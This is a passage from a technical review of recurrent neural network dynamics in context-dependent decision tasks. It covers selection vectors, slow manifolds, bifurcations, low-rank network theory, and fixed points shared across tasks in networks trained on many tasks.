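Constant evidence works the same way. With motion evidence m and colour evidence c, the motion-context equations become dx/dt = y + m + c and dy/dt = −y + m − c. The displacement y settles at m − c, and x then changes at a rate of 2m. If m = 0.1 and c = −0.3, the state moves right at 0.2 while staying 0.4 away from the line. In the colour context, y settles at the same value, but x moves left at 0.6. As in the trained network, the irrelevant evidence is still visible in y but doesn't affect the running total.

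A cue can reverse the sign of the coupling from y to x without changing any weights. Suppose y reaches x through two fast units with output weights of +1 and −1. The coupling is then the first unit's gain minus the second's. If the motion cue saturates the second unit and the colour cue saturates the first, the coupling is positive under the motion cue and negative under the colour cue.

Mante and colleagues expect the mechanism to extend easily to more inputs. The selection vector would have to be orthogonal to every irrelevant input but not to the relevant one, which is possible as long as the relevant input's direction is not a linear combination of the others. A network with 100 units has room for many such inputs, although training might not find the necessary weights.

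### Selection without a line attractor

Mante and colleagues trained two more networks of the same design and showed that the selection vector requires a slow direction but not a whole line of fixed points.

Mante and colleagues trained one network only on strong evidence, without internal noise. This task did not require averaging for long, and the network developed a saddle point between two attractors instead of a line attractor. Once the state left the saddle point, it quickly reached one of the attractors and ended in the same place however strong the evidence was. They trained the other network to reproduce the whole time course of a decision signal, including an "urgency" drift that grows toward one choice regardless of the evidence. This network had only one stable point in each context, and the state drifted toward it along a curve of slow points. They did not count this curve as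 even an approximate line attractor.

In all three networks, the left eigenvector at the slow points determined which evidence influenced the output. The account therefore makes separate claims about how a network selects evidence and how it stores it, so results that argue against a line attractor need not argue against the selection vector.

The slow direction seems to be common. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared line attractors across many networks trained on context-dependent integration. The networks all used essentially the same strategy, though plain networks integrated along a single mode and gated ones along several. The comparison started from the line-attractor description, so it can't show whether points on those lines would hold a value indefinitely.

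### Treating the average evidence as a parameter

Marraffa and colleagues reanalyzed a network of 100 tanh units trained on this task. The network apparently came from *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (2022), in which Krause, Cook and colleagues trained networks on several established tasks without constraining their weights. The average sensory inputs in training were ±0.009, ±0.036 and ±0.15, which are 0.3 times the strengths that Mante and colleagues tested. This network is closely comparable to the original one, but their fixed points need not match one by one.

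Mante and colleagues kept the sensory inputs off when they searched for fixed points, and treated evidence as pushing the network's state away from those points. Marraffa and colleagues instead removed the noise, held the evidence constant at its average value, and searched for fixed points under that input. This gives the cue period and the evidence period separate landscapes. During the evidence period, they usually found two attractors, with an unstable point on the boundary between their basins.

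To locate the boundary farther from the unstable point, they started the network from a grid of states on a plane through that point and measured how fast neighbouring states separated. States separate fastest along the boundary, where neighbours end at different attractors. Marraffa and colleagues attribute the correct choice to its larger basin, since random starting states are more likely to fall there. But each trial starts near zero, so a basin's size matters less than whether it contains that region.

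### Changing the cue moves the boundary

Marraffa and colleagues fixed the sensory inputs at s₁ = −0.15 and s₂ = 0.15 to isolate the effect of the cue. The correct answer is negative when the first input is relevant and positive when the second is. They then set the context inputs to c₁ = 1 − k and c₂ = k and raised k from 0 to 1, which gradually replaces one rule with the other.

The network kept the same two stable points and one unstable point throughout. The unstable point moved along the curve that joins the attractors, and the basin on one side grew as the other shrank. At k = 0.5, the unstable point passed the region where trials start, and states near zero began to move toward the other attractor.

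Only the boundary moves, as in the first section's one-variable example. Here the strongest conflicting evidence in the training range leads to opposite choices under the two cues, and reversing the choice does not require a bifurcation.

However, the result covers only one pair of strong, conflicting inputs. The intermediate cues also never occurred in training, where the context inputs were always (1, 0) or (0, 1). The interpolation shows that the fixed points at the two training cues connect smoothly along this path.

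### Changing the relevant evidence causes four bifurcations

With the second context fixed and the irrelevant input held at s₁ = 0.036, Marraffa and colleagues varied the relevant input s₂ from −0.15 to 0.15. The two choice attractors barely moved, but four saddle-node bifurcations occurred between about −0.015 and 0.020. Two of these each create a stable and an unstable point, and the other two each remove such a pair, so there are three fixed points at each end of the range. The bifurcations explain the stable point near the starting states at zero evidence and the different unstable points for positive and negative evidence, both described in the first section.

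A simple equation shows how one unstable point can take over from another:

dx/dt = x(x² − 0.04)(1 − x²) + s.

Its coefficients are arbitrary and do not come from the network. At s = 0, the attractors are at −1, 0 and 1, and the unstable points are at −0.2 and 0.2. As s increases, the middle attractor moves up and the upper unstable point moves down, until they meet at x = 0.114 and vanish when s = 0.00304. The lower unstable point remains as the boundary between the two choices. As s decreases from 0, the middle attractor instead meets the lower unstable point and both vanish, leaving the upper unstable point as the boundary. At s = 0.01, the boundary is at −0.28, so a state at zero moves to the upper attractor. At s = −0.01, the boundary is at 0.28, so the same state moves to the lower attractor.

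This exchange needs only two bifurcations, but the network has four, so the sequence must be more complicated. The weakest average inputs in training, ±0.009, fall inside the range where the bifurcations occur. If the middle attractor still exists at those values, the average evidence alone could leave the state undecided, and the network would need noise to reach a choice.

The middle attractor also distinguishes this network from Wong and Wang's decision model, in which a strong stimulus destabilizes the resting state even if it favours neither side. In this network, the middle state remains stable when the relevant evidence is zero, even though the irrelevant input is on.

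When Marraffa and colleagues held s₂ at 0.036 and varied the irrelevant input, s₁, from −0.036 to 0.036, the fixed points stayed the same and the motion between them barely changed. A selection vector orthogonal to the irrelevant input would produce this result. However, the largest s₁ they tested was only about a quarter of the strongest input used in training.

Near the starting states, the network has an unstable point at the midpoint of the cue change, where neither choice has an advantage, but a stable point when relevant evidence is absent. If the cue and the relevant evidence acted only through a single net push, these two cases would resemble each other. Strong conflicting inputs may cancel in their effect on the choice, but they still shift the operating points of the units and so change the dynamics. Whether a bifurcation appears between two inputs therefore depends on the path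 between them, as Driscoll and colleagues warned.

### The slow manifold

All these fixed points lie on or near one curve in the 100-dimensional state space. The curve is invariant, meaning a state that starts on it stays on it. Nearby states approach it quickly and then move along it more slowly. Marraffa and colleagues call it a slow manifold.

Their method starts from a fixed point with one eigenvalue well separated from the rest. The corresponding eigenvector gives a straight line that is accurate only close to the point. Among the curves that leave the point in that direction and remain invariant, they choose the smoothest, known as a spectral submanifold. It can bend, and it extends to regions where the linear approximation fails. They fit both the curve and the motion along it to simulated trajectories, using polynomials such as

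dη/dt = a₁η + a₂η² + a₃η³ + a₄η⁴ + a₅η⁵,

where η is the position along the curve measured from the fixed point. One variable then stands in for 100. On test trajectories, the average normalized error was about 0.03 with evidence on and 0.05 with it off.

During the cue period, the fixed point near the starting states is stable, and the curve leads toward it. The two choice attractors also exist, but states that start near zero don't reach their basins while the evidence is off. A state moves quickly onto the curve, then slowly along it toward the nearby fixed point, slowing further as it gets closer. Marraffa and colleagues argue that this slow approach only looks like a line of resting states. A search that accepts any sufficiently slow state could return a row of points along such a curve.

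The curve persists through the bifurcations that remove individual fixed points. Placing the curves for successive values of s₂ side by side gives a two-dimensional sheet, on which stable and unstable points appear, move and vanish. A theorem by Fenichel guarantees that an invariant curve persists under small changes if states are drawn onto it strongly enough compared with any contraction along it. Marraffa and colleagues checked this condition at the fixed points across the whole range of s₂ and gave a separate argument for the bifurcation value. An exact line of fixed points has no such guarantee of persisting under small changes, and they object to the ring attractor for the same reason. They use the same method to describe a network whose input sets its oscillation frequency.

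### Brief pulses, noise and long evidence

For weak inputs, the selection vector fits naturally into the slow-manifold account. If η is the position along the curve and f(η) is the speed along it without sensory evidence, then approximately

dη/dt = f(η) + (l·b) s/τ.

An exact line attractor has f = 0 between its two ends. In the reanalyzed network, f pulls nearby states toward the middle attractor and more distant states toward one of the choices. A constant input adds a constant to f, which moves the points where the total speed is zero. The same constant therefore both pushes the state along the curve and moves the basin boundary.

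This also bears on an apparent disagreement about input direction. Marraffa and colleagues conclude that the direction of the input doesn't determine the choice by itself, based on the case mentioned in the first section, where the input directly pushed toward the wrong choice. Their fitting method measures positions by perpendicular projection onto the slow direction. If they projected the input the same way, they measured its immediate push, r·b, which Mante and colleagues had already found to be a poor guide. Relevant evidence can push the wrong way at first and still have the correct lasting effect. In the two-dimensional example, an input of (−0.5, 1) in the motion context first pushes x by −0.5. As y decays, x gains 1 and ends at +0.5.

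The two accounts differ about f, by an amount that depends on how long one waits. We can see how much by comparing an exact line (dx/dt = s, with limits at −1 and 1) with the one-variable equation above, which has a decay time of 25 time units near its middle attractor.

| Test | Exact line | Slow approach to a middle attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse moves x to 0.1: x after 5, 25 and 100 units | 0.100, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.086, 0.042, 0.002 |
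| Pulse moves x to 0.25: final x | 0.25 | 1 |
| Constant evidence of 0.01: x after 5 units | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| Constant evidence of 0.01: time to reach 0.9 | 90 | about 39 |
| Constant evidence of 0.002: final x | 1 | 0.054 |
| Weak noisy evidence: relative signal-to-noise ratio after 5, 25 and 100 units | 2.24, 5.00, 10.0 | 2.23, 4.81, 6.94 |

On an exact line attractor, a brief pulse permanently shifts the network's state, and the effect of several pulses depends only on their total. With a middle attractor, a small pulse fades, but one large enough to carry the state past an unstable point grows into a full decision. Several small pulses may also produce a decision if they arrive close together, but not if they are far apart.

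When constant evidence lasts a long time, the predictions differ most if the evidence is weak. A perfect integrator eventually reaches a limit however small its input, while the system with a middle attractor settles at 0.054 and never reaches one. With stronger evidence, the same system reaches a limit sooner than the integrator, because its state speeds up once it passes 0.2.

On short trials, noisy evidence hardly separates the accounts. The last row of the table gives the ratio of the average displacement caused by the evidence to the random spread caused by independent noise, as long as x stays small. After five units, the slow attractor loses almost nothing, because most of the earlier samples still count. After 100 units, its ratio is about 30 percent lower, because much of the early evidence's effect on the state has decayed. Closer to a choice attractor, early samples can count more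 than later ones, because once they have carried the state past the unstable point, later samples have to work against a growing drift.

Noise also limits how much the average evidence can explain. In a landscape computed from the average, the same starting state always leads to the same choice, but the trained network has to choose based on variable samples. Marraffa and colleagues extend their method to noise by treating it as a small, bounded disturbance that slightly moves the fixed points and the manifold, and they demonstrate this for the cue period. Errors on weak evidence depend on larger deviations, in which noise pushes the state across the basin boundary while evidence is arriving.

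The accounts therefore agree closely when a trial is short compared with the slow decay time, but conflict when it is long. Mante and colleagues found almost perfect integration in their network, so any drift along its line must have been slow relative to a trial. This is consistent with a middle attractor but is not direct evidence for one. Their pulses show that the recurrent dynamics select the relevant evidence, and the later analysis does not contradict this. The pulse analysis depends mainly on the fast return to the line, so it provides less information about how long the new position lasts.

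Marraffa and colleagues make a strong case that their network has few true fixed points, but they do not report its slow decay time or test its response to brief pulses. One could settle the question by starting the network at many positions along the line, leaving the cue on and the sensory inputs off, and running it far beyond the length of a trial, as Sussillo and Barak did with their averaging network. If all the states near the middle drift to the same place, the line is a slow path to one attractor. If they stop at different positions, at least some of the points that Mante and colleagues found are true fixed points.

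## Low-rank networks: how a cue changes gain and removes attractors

Marraffa and colleagues replaced 100 variables with one by fitting a curve to simulated activity. In a low-rank network, a similar reduction follows from the weights, so we can calculate how a cue changes the fixed points.

### From N equations to one

A rank-one weight matrix contains only two lists of N numbers, m and n, and the weight from unit j to unit i is mᵢnⱼ/N. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks whose weights are the sum of one or two such matrices and a random matrix. Without the random part, a rank-one network with a constant cue c follows

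dx/dt = −x + m · (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ φ(xⱼ) + c.

As in the network of Mante and colleagues, x holds the units' summed inputs and φ(x) their outputs. Time is in units of τ. The sum over j is a single number, so the recurrent connections can push the state only along m. The list n determines how strongly the present activity produces that push. Any part of x that is not a multiple of m or c decays within a few time constants, which leaves x = κm + c. The N equations then become one:

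dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ φ(κmⱼ + cⱼ).

This step involves no approximation. A network with R pairs of lists has R variables like κ, one for each m.

The next step assumes that N is large and that each unit's values of m, n and c come from a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The sum then becomes an average over that distribution. Integration by parts splits this average into the covariance between n and the total drive, κm + c, multiplied by the average slope of φ:

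dκ/dt = −κ + (σₙₘ κ + σₙ꜀) G.

The overlap σₙₘ is the average of nⱼmⱼ across units, and σₙ꜀ is the average of nⱼcⱼ. G is the mean gain, which depends on the variance of the drive across units,

D = σₘ² κ² + 2σₘ꜀ κ + σ꜀².

The equation resembles the one for the single self-exciting unit, with σₙₘ in place of the weight w and σₙ꜀ in place of the bias b. A cue can therefore add a bias by overlapping with n, or lower G by spreading the units' drives more widely.

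The random part of the weights also spreads the drives and lowers G, and if it is strong enough, the activity becomes chaotic. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic simulated a network of 3,500 units and found that its average response to a step input stayed mainly in the plane of m and the input, as the theory predicts. They point out that any weight matrix has a low-rank approximation and conjecture that this low-rank structure determines what trained networks compute, but they leave open how good the approximation has to be.

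### A cue that overlaps with n

The mean gain has a simple formula if the response is φ(x) = erf(√π x/2), an S-shaped curve very similar to tanh, with a slope of one at zero:

G = 1/√(1 + πD/2).

Let σₙₘ = 2 and σₘ = 1. Without input, κ = 0 is an unstable fixed point. At any other fixed point, the feedback 2G must equal one, so the mean gain G must be ½. This requires D = 6/π, which gives two attractors at κ = ±1.38.

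If n varies widely enough across units, even an input too weak to have more than a negligible effect on D can have an overlap of σₙ꜀ = 0.3. Such an input moves the lower attractor from −1.38 to −1.13, the unstable point from 0 to −0.33, and the upper attractor from 1.38 to 1.56. At σₙ꜀ = 0.47, the lower attractor and the unstable point meet at −0.74 and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found the same bifurcation in a tanh network with an overlap of 3.5 and a random part in its weights.

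They used this bifurcation to build a network that reverses its response to a stimulus when the context changes. The network must respond to stimulus A only in context A and to stimulus B only in context B. It has two pairs of lists, each with an m and an n. The first n overlaps with stimulus A, the second n with stimulus B, and both m lists with the output weights. The first m and n also overlap with each other along the direction of cue A, and the second m and n along the direction of cue B.

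The cue stays on throughout the trial, and the network starts in the lower of two attractors. Under cue A, a later stimulus A is strong enough to remove this attractor in a bifurcation, so the state jumps to the upper one and the network responds. Under cue B, the threshold for stimulus A is higher, so the same stimulus leaves the lower attractor in place and the network does not respond.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used the same design for a version of Mante and colleagues' task with noisy evidence, in which the network should respond only if the relevant evidence exceeds a threshold. Because the two contexts are symmetrical, the two overlaps are equal, which alone would produce a ring of fixed points. The shared component along the output weights leaves only two stable states, but the state still moves slowly near the former ring, which averages out the noise. Even without the shared component,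 the ring is exact only in an infinitely large network. Simulated networks always settled at a few points on it, which supports Marraffa and colleagues' objection to taking ring attractors literally. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed these weights rather than training them, so the example shows what two pairs of lists can do, but not what training would produce.

### A cue that only lowers the gain

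Suppose instead that the cue varies randomly from unit to unit and overlaps with neither n nor m. It pushes some units up and others down, so it has no net effect on κ. But it moves many units to flatter parts of their response curves. With the same overlap of 2, the attractors lie where κ² + σ꜀² = 6/π, or

κ = ±√(6/π − σ꜀²).

| Variance of the cue | Attractors | Mean gain at κ = 0 | Growth rate at κ = 0 | Decay rate at the outer attractors |
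|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | ±0.95 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | ±0.64 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1.91 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | none left |
| 3 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.16 | none left |

When the variance reaches 6/π, about 1.91, the two attractors merge with the unstable point between them, leaving one attractor at zero. The same pitchfork bifurcation occurs in the single unit when w falls to one, but here the weights stay the same and the cue is only added to each unit's input.

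A network that stores one bit in the sign of κ keeps the bit during a cue of variance 1. The cue moves the state from 1.38 to 0.95, and the state returns to 1.38 when the cue ends. A cue of variance 3 makes the state decay toward zero, which erases the bit if the cue lasts long enough. When the cue ends, zero becomes unstable again, and noise determines which attractor the state moves to.

The two effects also interact, because lowering the gain makes a memory easier to replace. With a cue of variance 1, the overlap needed to remove the lower attractor falls from 0.47 to 0.14. A stimulus with an overlap of 0.3 would then overwrite a stored bit that would survive without the cue.

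Inputs alone can also move the network from one memory to the other without a jump, by taking it around the cusp described earlier. Raising the cue's variance far enough leaves only one attractor. An input that overlaps with n can then push this attractor to the other side, and removing first the cue and then this input leaves the network in the other memory.

### A uniform cue

A cue can also give every unit the same push, μ. If n still averages zero, this cue does not push κ either, but it lowers the mean gain further:

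G = exp(−πμ²/(4 + 2πD))/√(1 + πD/2),

where D is again the variance of the drive. For small κ, a push of 2 reduces the gain to 0.043. A random cue with the same mean square, a variance of 4, reduces it only to 0.37, because many units receive little of the cue and stay responsive.

A uniform cue can create an attractor as well as remove one. With an overlap of 5 and no cue, the network has attractors at ±3.91 and an unstable fixed point at zero. A cue of μ = 2 moves these attractors to ±3.23, makes the fixed point at zero stable, and adds unstable fixed points at ±1.11. Near zero, the cue puts all the units in the flat part of their curves, so the feedback is weak. Farther out, κm cancels the cue in some units and makes them responsive again, so the feedback is stronger. The fixed point at zero becomes stable once μ exceeds 1.43.

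In Wong and Wang's model, by contrast, a common input destabilizes the undecided state. Which effect occurs depends on where the units operate without the input.

### Why selection by gain needs subpopulations

In the one-population equation, G multiplies every overlap equally. If two stimuli overlap with n by a and b, their combined effect on κ is (a + b)G. A cue that lowers G weakens both effects by the same factor, so it cannot make one stimulus relevant and the other irrelevant. The network that Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed avoids this limit with thresholds and two pairs of lists.

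A cue can also select a stimulus in a rank-one network if the units belong to populations with separate gains. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) develops the theory for this case. A population is a group of units whose values of m and n follow their own Gaussian distribution, and units in different populations can connect to each other. The mean gain of each population scales its contribution to the dynamics. The paper shows that a network of rank R with enough populations can approximate any dynamical system in R variables. With only one zero-mean Gaussian population, the dynamics are very limited. A rank-one network of this kind with no input, for example, can have at most two attractors.

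Suppose a rank-one network has two populations of equal size. Stimulus A overlaps with n only in the first population and stimulus B only in the second, by the same amount. The cue for context A adds an input of 2 to every unit in the second population and nothing to the first. Near κ = 0, the gain is then 1 in the first population and 0.043 in the second, so stimulus A has about 23 times as much effect on κ as stimulus B. The cue for context B adds the same input to the first population instead, which gives stimulus B the larger effect.

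Silencing one population also removes nearly half of the feedback. If m has unit variance and the overlap between m and n is 1.92 in each population, the average feedback near κ = 0 is 1.00 under either cue. Small displacements of κ then neither grow nor decay, so the network can accumulate weak evidence. With both cues off, the feedback is 1.92 and the network has attractors at κ = ±1.31. Switching on either cue therefore both merges these attractors and selects a stimulus.

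The selection weakens as κ grows, so in this example the network filters out irrelevant evidence best before it reaches a decision. At κ = 1, the gain is 0.62 for the relevant stimulus and 0.18 for the irrelevant one, a ratio of only 3.4. The ratio falls because recurrent drive makes some of the silenced units responsive again. A stronger cue would delay this.

In *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) trained many rank-one networks on a version of Mante and colleagues' task that presents evidence in brief pulses, and found that rank one was enough to solve it.

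One can test whether a trained network depends on subpopulations by fitting a distribution to its weights, drawing new weights from that distribution, and checking whether the resampled network still does the task. If a single Gaussian population is enough, the grouping of the units is unimportant. The task depends on the grouping if resampling from one population fails but resampling from several succeeds. However, a failure can also mean that the fitted distribution missed some other feature of the weights. Inactivating each group separately would be a more direct test. In the two-population example, removing the first group should impair decisions about A much more than decisions about B.

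*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* compares trained and resampled networks in a model of the auditory cortex. The network chooses between left, right and no response, with two of these available in each context. Stimuli are brief, while the context input lasts for the whole trial. Training changes only the recurrent weights and context inputs. The stimulus inputs and output weights stay fixed at random values. The paper concludes that the trained network has a non-random population structure and selects the relevant stimulus by gating populations. This structure cannot come from training the stimulus inputs to reach separate groups of units, because those inputs were not trained.

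### Cues that multiply the weights

So far, every cue has been an addition to the units' inputs, and has changed the gain only by moving units along their response curves. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, let the context act on the weights directly. Their model is based on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change the strength of connections between neurons. A small recurrent network receives the cue and produces several numbers between zero and one. Each number sₖ multiplies one outer product in the weights of a larger network:

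W = Σₖ sₖ ℓₖ rₖᵀ,

where ℓₖ and rₖ correspond to m and n.

In the rank-one example with an overlap of 2, a factor s reduces the overlap to 2s. The attractors then lie at κ = ±√(2(4s² − 1)/π) and merge when s falls to ½. A factor of 0.78 puts them at ±0.95, where an additive cue of variance 1 also puts them. In a rank-one network, the two kinds of cue can therefore have much the same effect on the attractors.

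Multiplication has an advantage when there are several outer products, because the cue can scale each one separately even if all the units belong to a single population. Costacurta and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network whose outer products are symmetric and do not overlap. Activity along each direction ℓₖ decays at the rate (1 − sₖ)/τ, so it persists when the factor sₖ is near one and fades when sₖ is near zero. They compare these factors to the forget gates of a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which are learned gates that determine how much of the previous state to keep.

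They tested the model on four tasks in which the network reports an angle or its opposite, either from memory or while the angle is visible. They trained the model on three of the tasks, then froze the larger network and trained only the small one on the fourth. This worked more consistently than retraining the input weights of an ordinary low-rank network, even though that network had more adjustable weights. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of multiplication, because retraining could also change the small network's recurrent dynamics.

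The multiplicative model is harder to treat as a frozen-input system. The connections inside both networks are fixed after training, but the larger network's effective weights depend on the smaller network's state. One can still calculate a landscape for each set of multiplicative factors if the factors change slowly. Costacurta and colleagues made the smaller network's time constant ten times as long as the larger network's, so this is a reasonable approximation over short periods, although the landscape changes over longer ones.

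### Many tasks in one network

A solvable model extends the low-rank theory to a network that contains the dynamics of many tasks, where a "task" is a single dynamical pattern, such as a pair of attractors or a repeating cycle. The network's weight matrix is a sum of low-rank matrices, one for each task, each with an adjustable strength. All the lists are Gaussian, and lists for different tasks are independent.

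Independent lists hardly overlap in a large network, so one might expect the tasks not to interfere. But they share the same units and therefore the same mean gain. Take two rank-one tasks with overlaps of 2 and 1.8:

dκ₁/dt = −κ₁ + 2κ₁G,  dκ₂/dt = −κ₂ + 1.8κ₂G,

with G = 1/√(1 + π(κ₁² + κ₂²)/2). By itself, the second task has attractors at κ₂ = ±1.19, where G = 0.56. In the combined network these points are saddles, because at that gain any small κ₁ grows at a rate of 0.11. It keeps growing until G falls to 0.50, where κ₂ decays at a rate of 0.1. The first task's attractors survive and the second task's do not.

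Simulations of the model showed the same competition between a repeating cycle and a pair of attractors. When the cycle was stronger, the state first approached one of the two attractors, then left it as the cycle grew. With strengths of 2 for the cycle and 2.2 for the attractors, the attractors dominated and the cycle died out. The initial state did not affect which task dominated in the end.

An additive cue cannot reverse this result in a single Gaussian population. A cue that only lowers the gain weakens both tasks by the same factor, so the first remains stronger. An input that overlaps with the second task's n pushes κ₂ away from zero and, if strong enough, suppresses κ₁. But it stabilizes only one of the second task's two states, the one on the side it pushes toward. At any fixed point on the other side with κ₁ = 0, the mean gain is above 0.56, so κ₁ still grows and the fixed point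 is unstable.

Strengthening the second task's weights does restore its attractors. Multiplying the second matrix by 1.2 raises its overlap to 2.16 and makes both attractors stable again. Any factor above 1.11 would be enough. The first task doesn't need to be switched off, because the growth of κ₂ lowers the gain, which suppresses κ₁.

When the number of tasks is proportional to the number of units, the small accidental overlaps between tasks add up, and the activity can become chaotic. If no task is strong enough to dominate, each task's variables fluctuate near zero. They show traces of the task's dynamics, such as a weak oscillation, but have no attractors of their own, because the mean gain is roughly constant and each task behaves almost like a noisy linear system. In the simplest case, a task dominates when the product of its strength, the mean gain, and the largest real part of its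 overlap matrix's eigenvalues exceeds one.

Just above this threshold, the selected task runs with little noise in its variables while individual units still fluctuate chaotically. At a higher strength, the chaos stops. In simulations where the other tasks had a strength of 2, raising one task's strength to as much as 4.25 made its cycle appear, while additive inputs along one of that task's directions did not. The threshold rises with the number of tasks. The required change affects only one of the weight matrix's many components, so it is small compared with the whole matrix but can be large for that component.

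The model's conclusion about additive cues depends on the model having only one population. If different tasks relied on populations with separate gains, an additive cue could strengthen one task relative to another, as in the two-population example. The networks of Driscoll and colleagues switch among 15 tasks using only additive cues, so training must produce some structure that this model lacks. The model also assumes that the tasks' lists are independent, which rules out shared dynamics, whereas different tasks in those trained networks can use the same fixed points.

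## Networks trained on many tasks: which fixed points survive a change of cue

In the solvable model with many tasks, an additive cue could not favour one task over another, but trained networks do use such cues to switch tasks. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained a single network on 20 tasks that test memory, decision-making, categorisation and inhibitory control, with an added input to indicate the current task. After training, the units formed clusters. Silencing one cluster impaired a set of related tasks and left the others intact. To find out why, Driscoll and colleagues used a simplified version of this design and compared the network's fixed points under different inputs.

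### Fifteen tasks and twenty inputs

One of the 20 inputs is a fixation signal. In most tasks it stays at 1 while the network has to withhold its response, then drops to 0 to signal that the network should respond. Four inputs carry two stimuli, one in each of two "modalities". Each stimulus is a direction θ on a circle with a strength A, which the network receives as A sin θ and A cos θ. The remaining 15 inputs are the task cues, with one at 1 and the others at 0. Two of the network's three outputs give the direction of the response, and the third shows whether the network is still fixating. A response counts as correct if it falls within 18 degrees of the target.

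Yang and colleagues' network could receive several stimuli in the same modality at once. Two numbers cannot represent that, so Driscoll and colleagues dropped five of the 20 tasks. Any two cues differ by the same amount, so the cues give no hint that two tasks are related, and the network has to learn any relationship between them. The fixed-point comparisons involve these tasks:

| Task | Correct response | When to respond |
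|---|---|---|
| MemoryPro | Toward the stimulus | After a delay without the stimulus |
| MemoryAnti | Away from the stimulus | After a delay without the stimulus |
| DelayAnti | Away from the stimulus | At the go signal, with the stimulus still on |
| ReactPro | Toward the stimulus | Immediately |
| ReactCategoryPro | Toward the second stimulus, if both lie in the same half of the circle | Immediately |
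| ReactCategoryAnti | Toward the second stimulus, if they lie in opposite halves | Immediately |
| IntegrationModality1 and 2 | Toward the stronger of two successive stimuli in that modality | After a further delay |

Every trial starts with a context period, in which only the fixation signal and the cue are on. Stimulus, memory and response periods follow, depending on the task. Their lengths vary at random so that the timing of the next change is unpredictable. Apart from noise, the inputs are constant within each period, so each period has its own frozen-input system.

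The network receives the same inputs during the context and memory periods of a trial, so it has the same fixed points in both. It behaves differently in the two periods only because the stimulus between them has moved its state.

### A ring that tilts toward the output

Driscoll and colleagues first trained a network of 256 units on MemoryPro alone. During the context period, the state settles at a fixed point at the centre of a ring of other fixed points. The stimulus changes the landscape, and the state moves outward toward a fixed point whose location depends on the stimulus direction. When the stimulus ends, the original landscape returns, but the state is now near the ring. It moves onto the ring and stays, and its position there encodes the stimulus direction.

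The network has to hold this memory without responding yet. Each output is a weighted sum of unit activities, so a movement of the state at right angles to the output weights leaves the output unchanged. Write the states on the ring as

h(θ) = p + a(e₁ cos θ + e₂ sin θ),

where p is the centre, a is the radius, and e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions of unit length. An output with weights w then equals

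w·p + a(w·e₁) cos θ + a(w·e₂) sin θ.

If w is perpendicular to both e₁ and e₂, the output is the same for every θ. Driscoll and colleagues found the ring in roughly this position during the memory period. In the response period, when the fixation input is zero, they found a ring again, but it was tilted toward the output weights, so the remembered direction appeared in the output. If e₁ tilts 30 degrees toward w, for example, θ changes the output half as much as it would if e₁ pointed along w.

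They then interpolated between the memory and response inputs and found an approximate ring at every step. They concluded that the network uses the same ring in both periods and that the fixation signal only rotates it.

The softplus response of the units suggests how changing a single input could tilt a ring. Suppose a unit that drives the output receives cos θ from the units that hold the memory. If the fixation signal adds −4, the unit's total input lies between −5 and −3, and its activity varies by only 0.04 over all directions. Without the fixation signal, the input lies between −1 and 1 and the activity varies by 1, so the ring now extends along this unit's axis. This example shows only what is possible, but one of the lesions described below fits it well.

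### Opposite responses from the same ring

The next network learned both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti. During the stimulus period, as described in the opening section, the cue moves an unstable point smoothly between two stable ones, and the state ends at a different stable point in each task. After the stimulus period, both tasks use the same ring. A stimulus at 90 degrees sends the state toward the part of the ring for a 90-degree response in MemoryPro and a 270-degree response in MemoryAnti. The ring therefore stores the response direction, not the stimulus direction, so no later step has to reverse the direction.

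When Driscoll and colleagues interpolated between the two cues during the context, memory and response periods, the fixed points of one task again connected smoothly to those of the other. They use the term "dynamical motif" for the dynamics around a set of fixed points that carries out one computation. In this network, the tasks share a memory motif, and the cue mainly determines where on the ring the state arrives.

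Other networks trained on the two tasks arranged their fixed points differently, but the fixed points again persisted as the input changed, and the tasks often shared them.

### Which tasks use the same units

Fifteen tasks form 105 pairs, and most pairs have several periods to compare. Driscoll and colleagues therefore used a simpler measure, adapted from Yang and colleagues, to find periods that might share a motif. They ran the network on many stimuli without its internal noise and calculated how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli in each period. They then divided each unit's variances by that unit's largest variance. The resulting variance matrix has a row for each task period and a column for each unit.

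Training penalised activity, so a unit whose activity varies with the stimulus probably contributes to the computation. Sorting similar units and similar task periods together produced blocks, in each of which a group of units was active in a group of related periods. Response periods, for example, fell into separate groups depending on whether the network had to respond immediately to a new stimulus or from memory. The task periods that matched no others belonged to ReactAnti and to two tasks in which the network compares the exact directions of successive stimuli.

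Driscoll and colleagues repeated the analysis for 48 combinations of settings, with three networks for each. The pattern of similarities between task periods was more alike among trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, so it reflected learning as well as the structure of the inputs. In networks of tanh units, most units took part in many periods. The task periods still had a similar pattern of correlations, but the activity for each group of periods lay along combinations of units, so sorting individual units would miss this organisation. The clusters in softplus networks therefore result partly from the penalty combined with units that cannot have negative activity.

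Shared activity also doesn't imply shared dynamics, because the same units can take part in different computations. Driscoll and colleagues used the matrix to choose pairs, then compared the fixed points within each pair in a 128-unit network trained on all 15 tasks.

During the memory period, the two category tasks shared two point attractors, which are enough because the network has to store only which half of the circle the first stimulus was in. IntegrationModality1 and IntegrationModality2 shared a ring. In those tasks, the network must also store the first stimulus's strength to compare it with the second's. For a related pair of tasks in which both modalities are present, Driscoll and colleagues report a plane attractor, a two-dimensional sheet that can store both strength and direction.

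### A shared decision boundary and an unshared one

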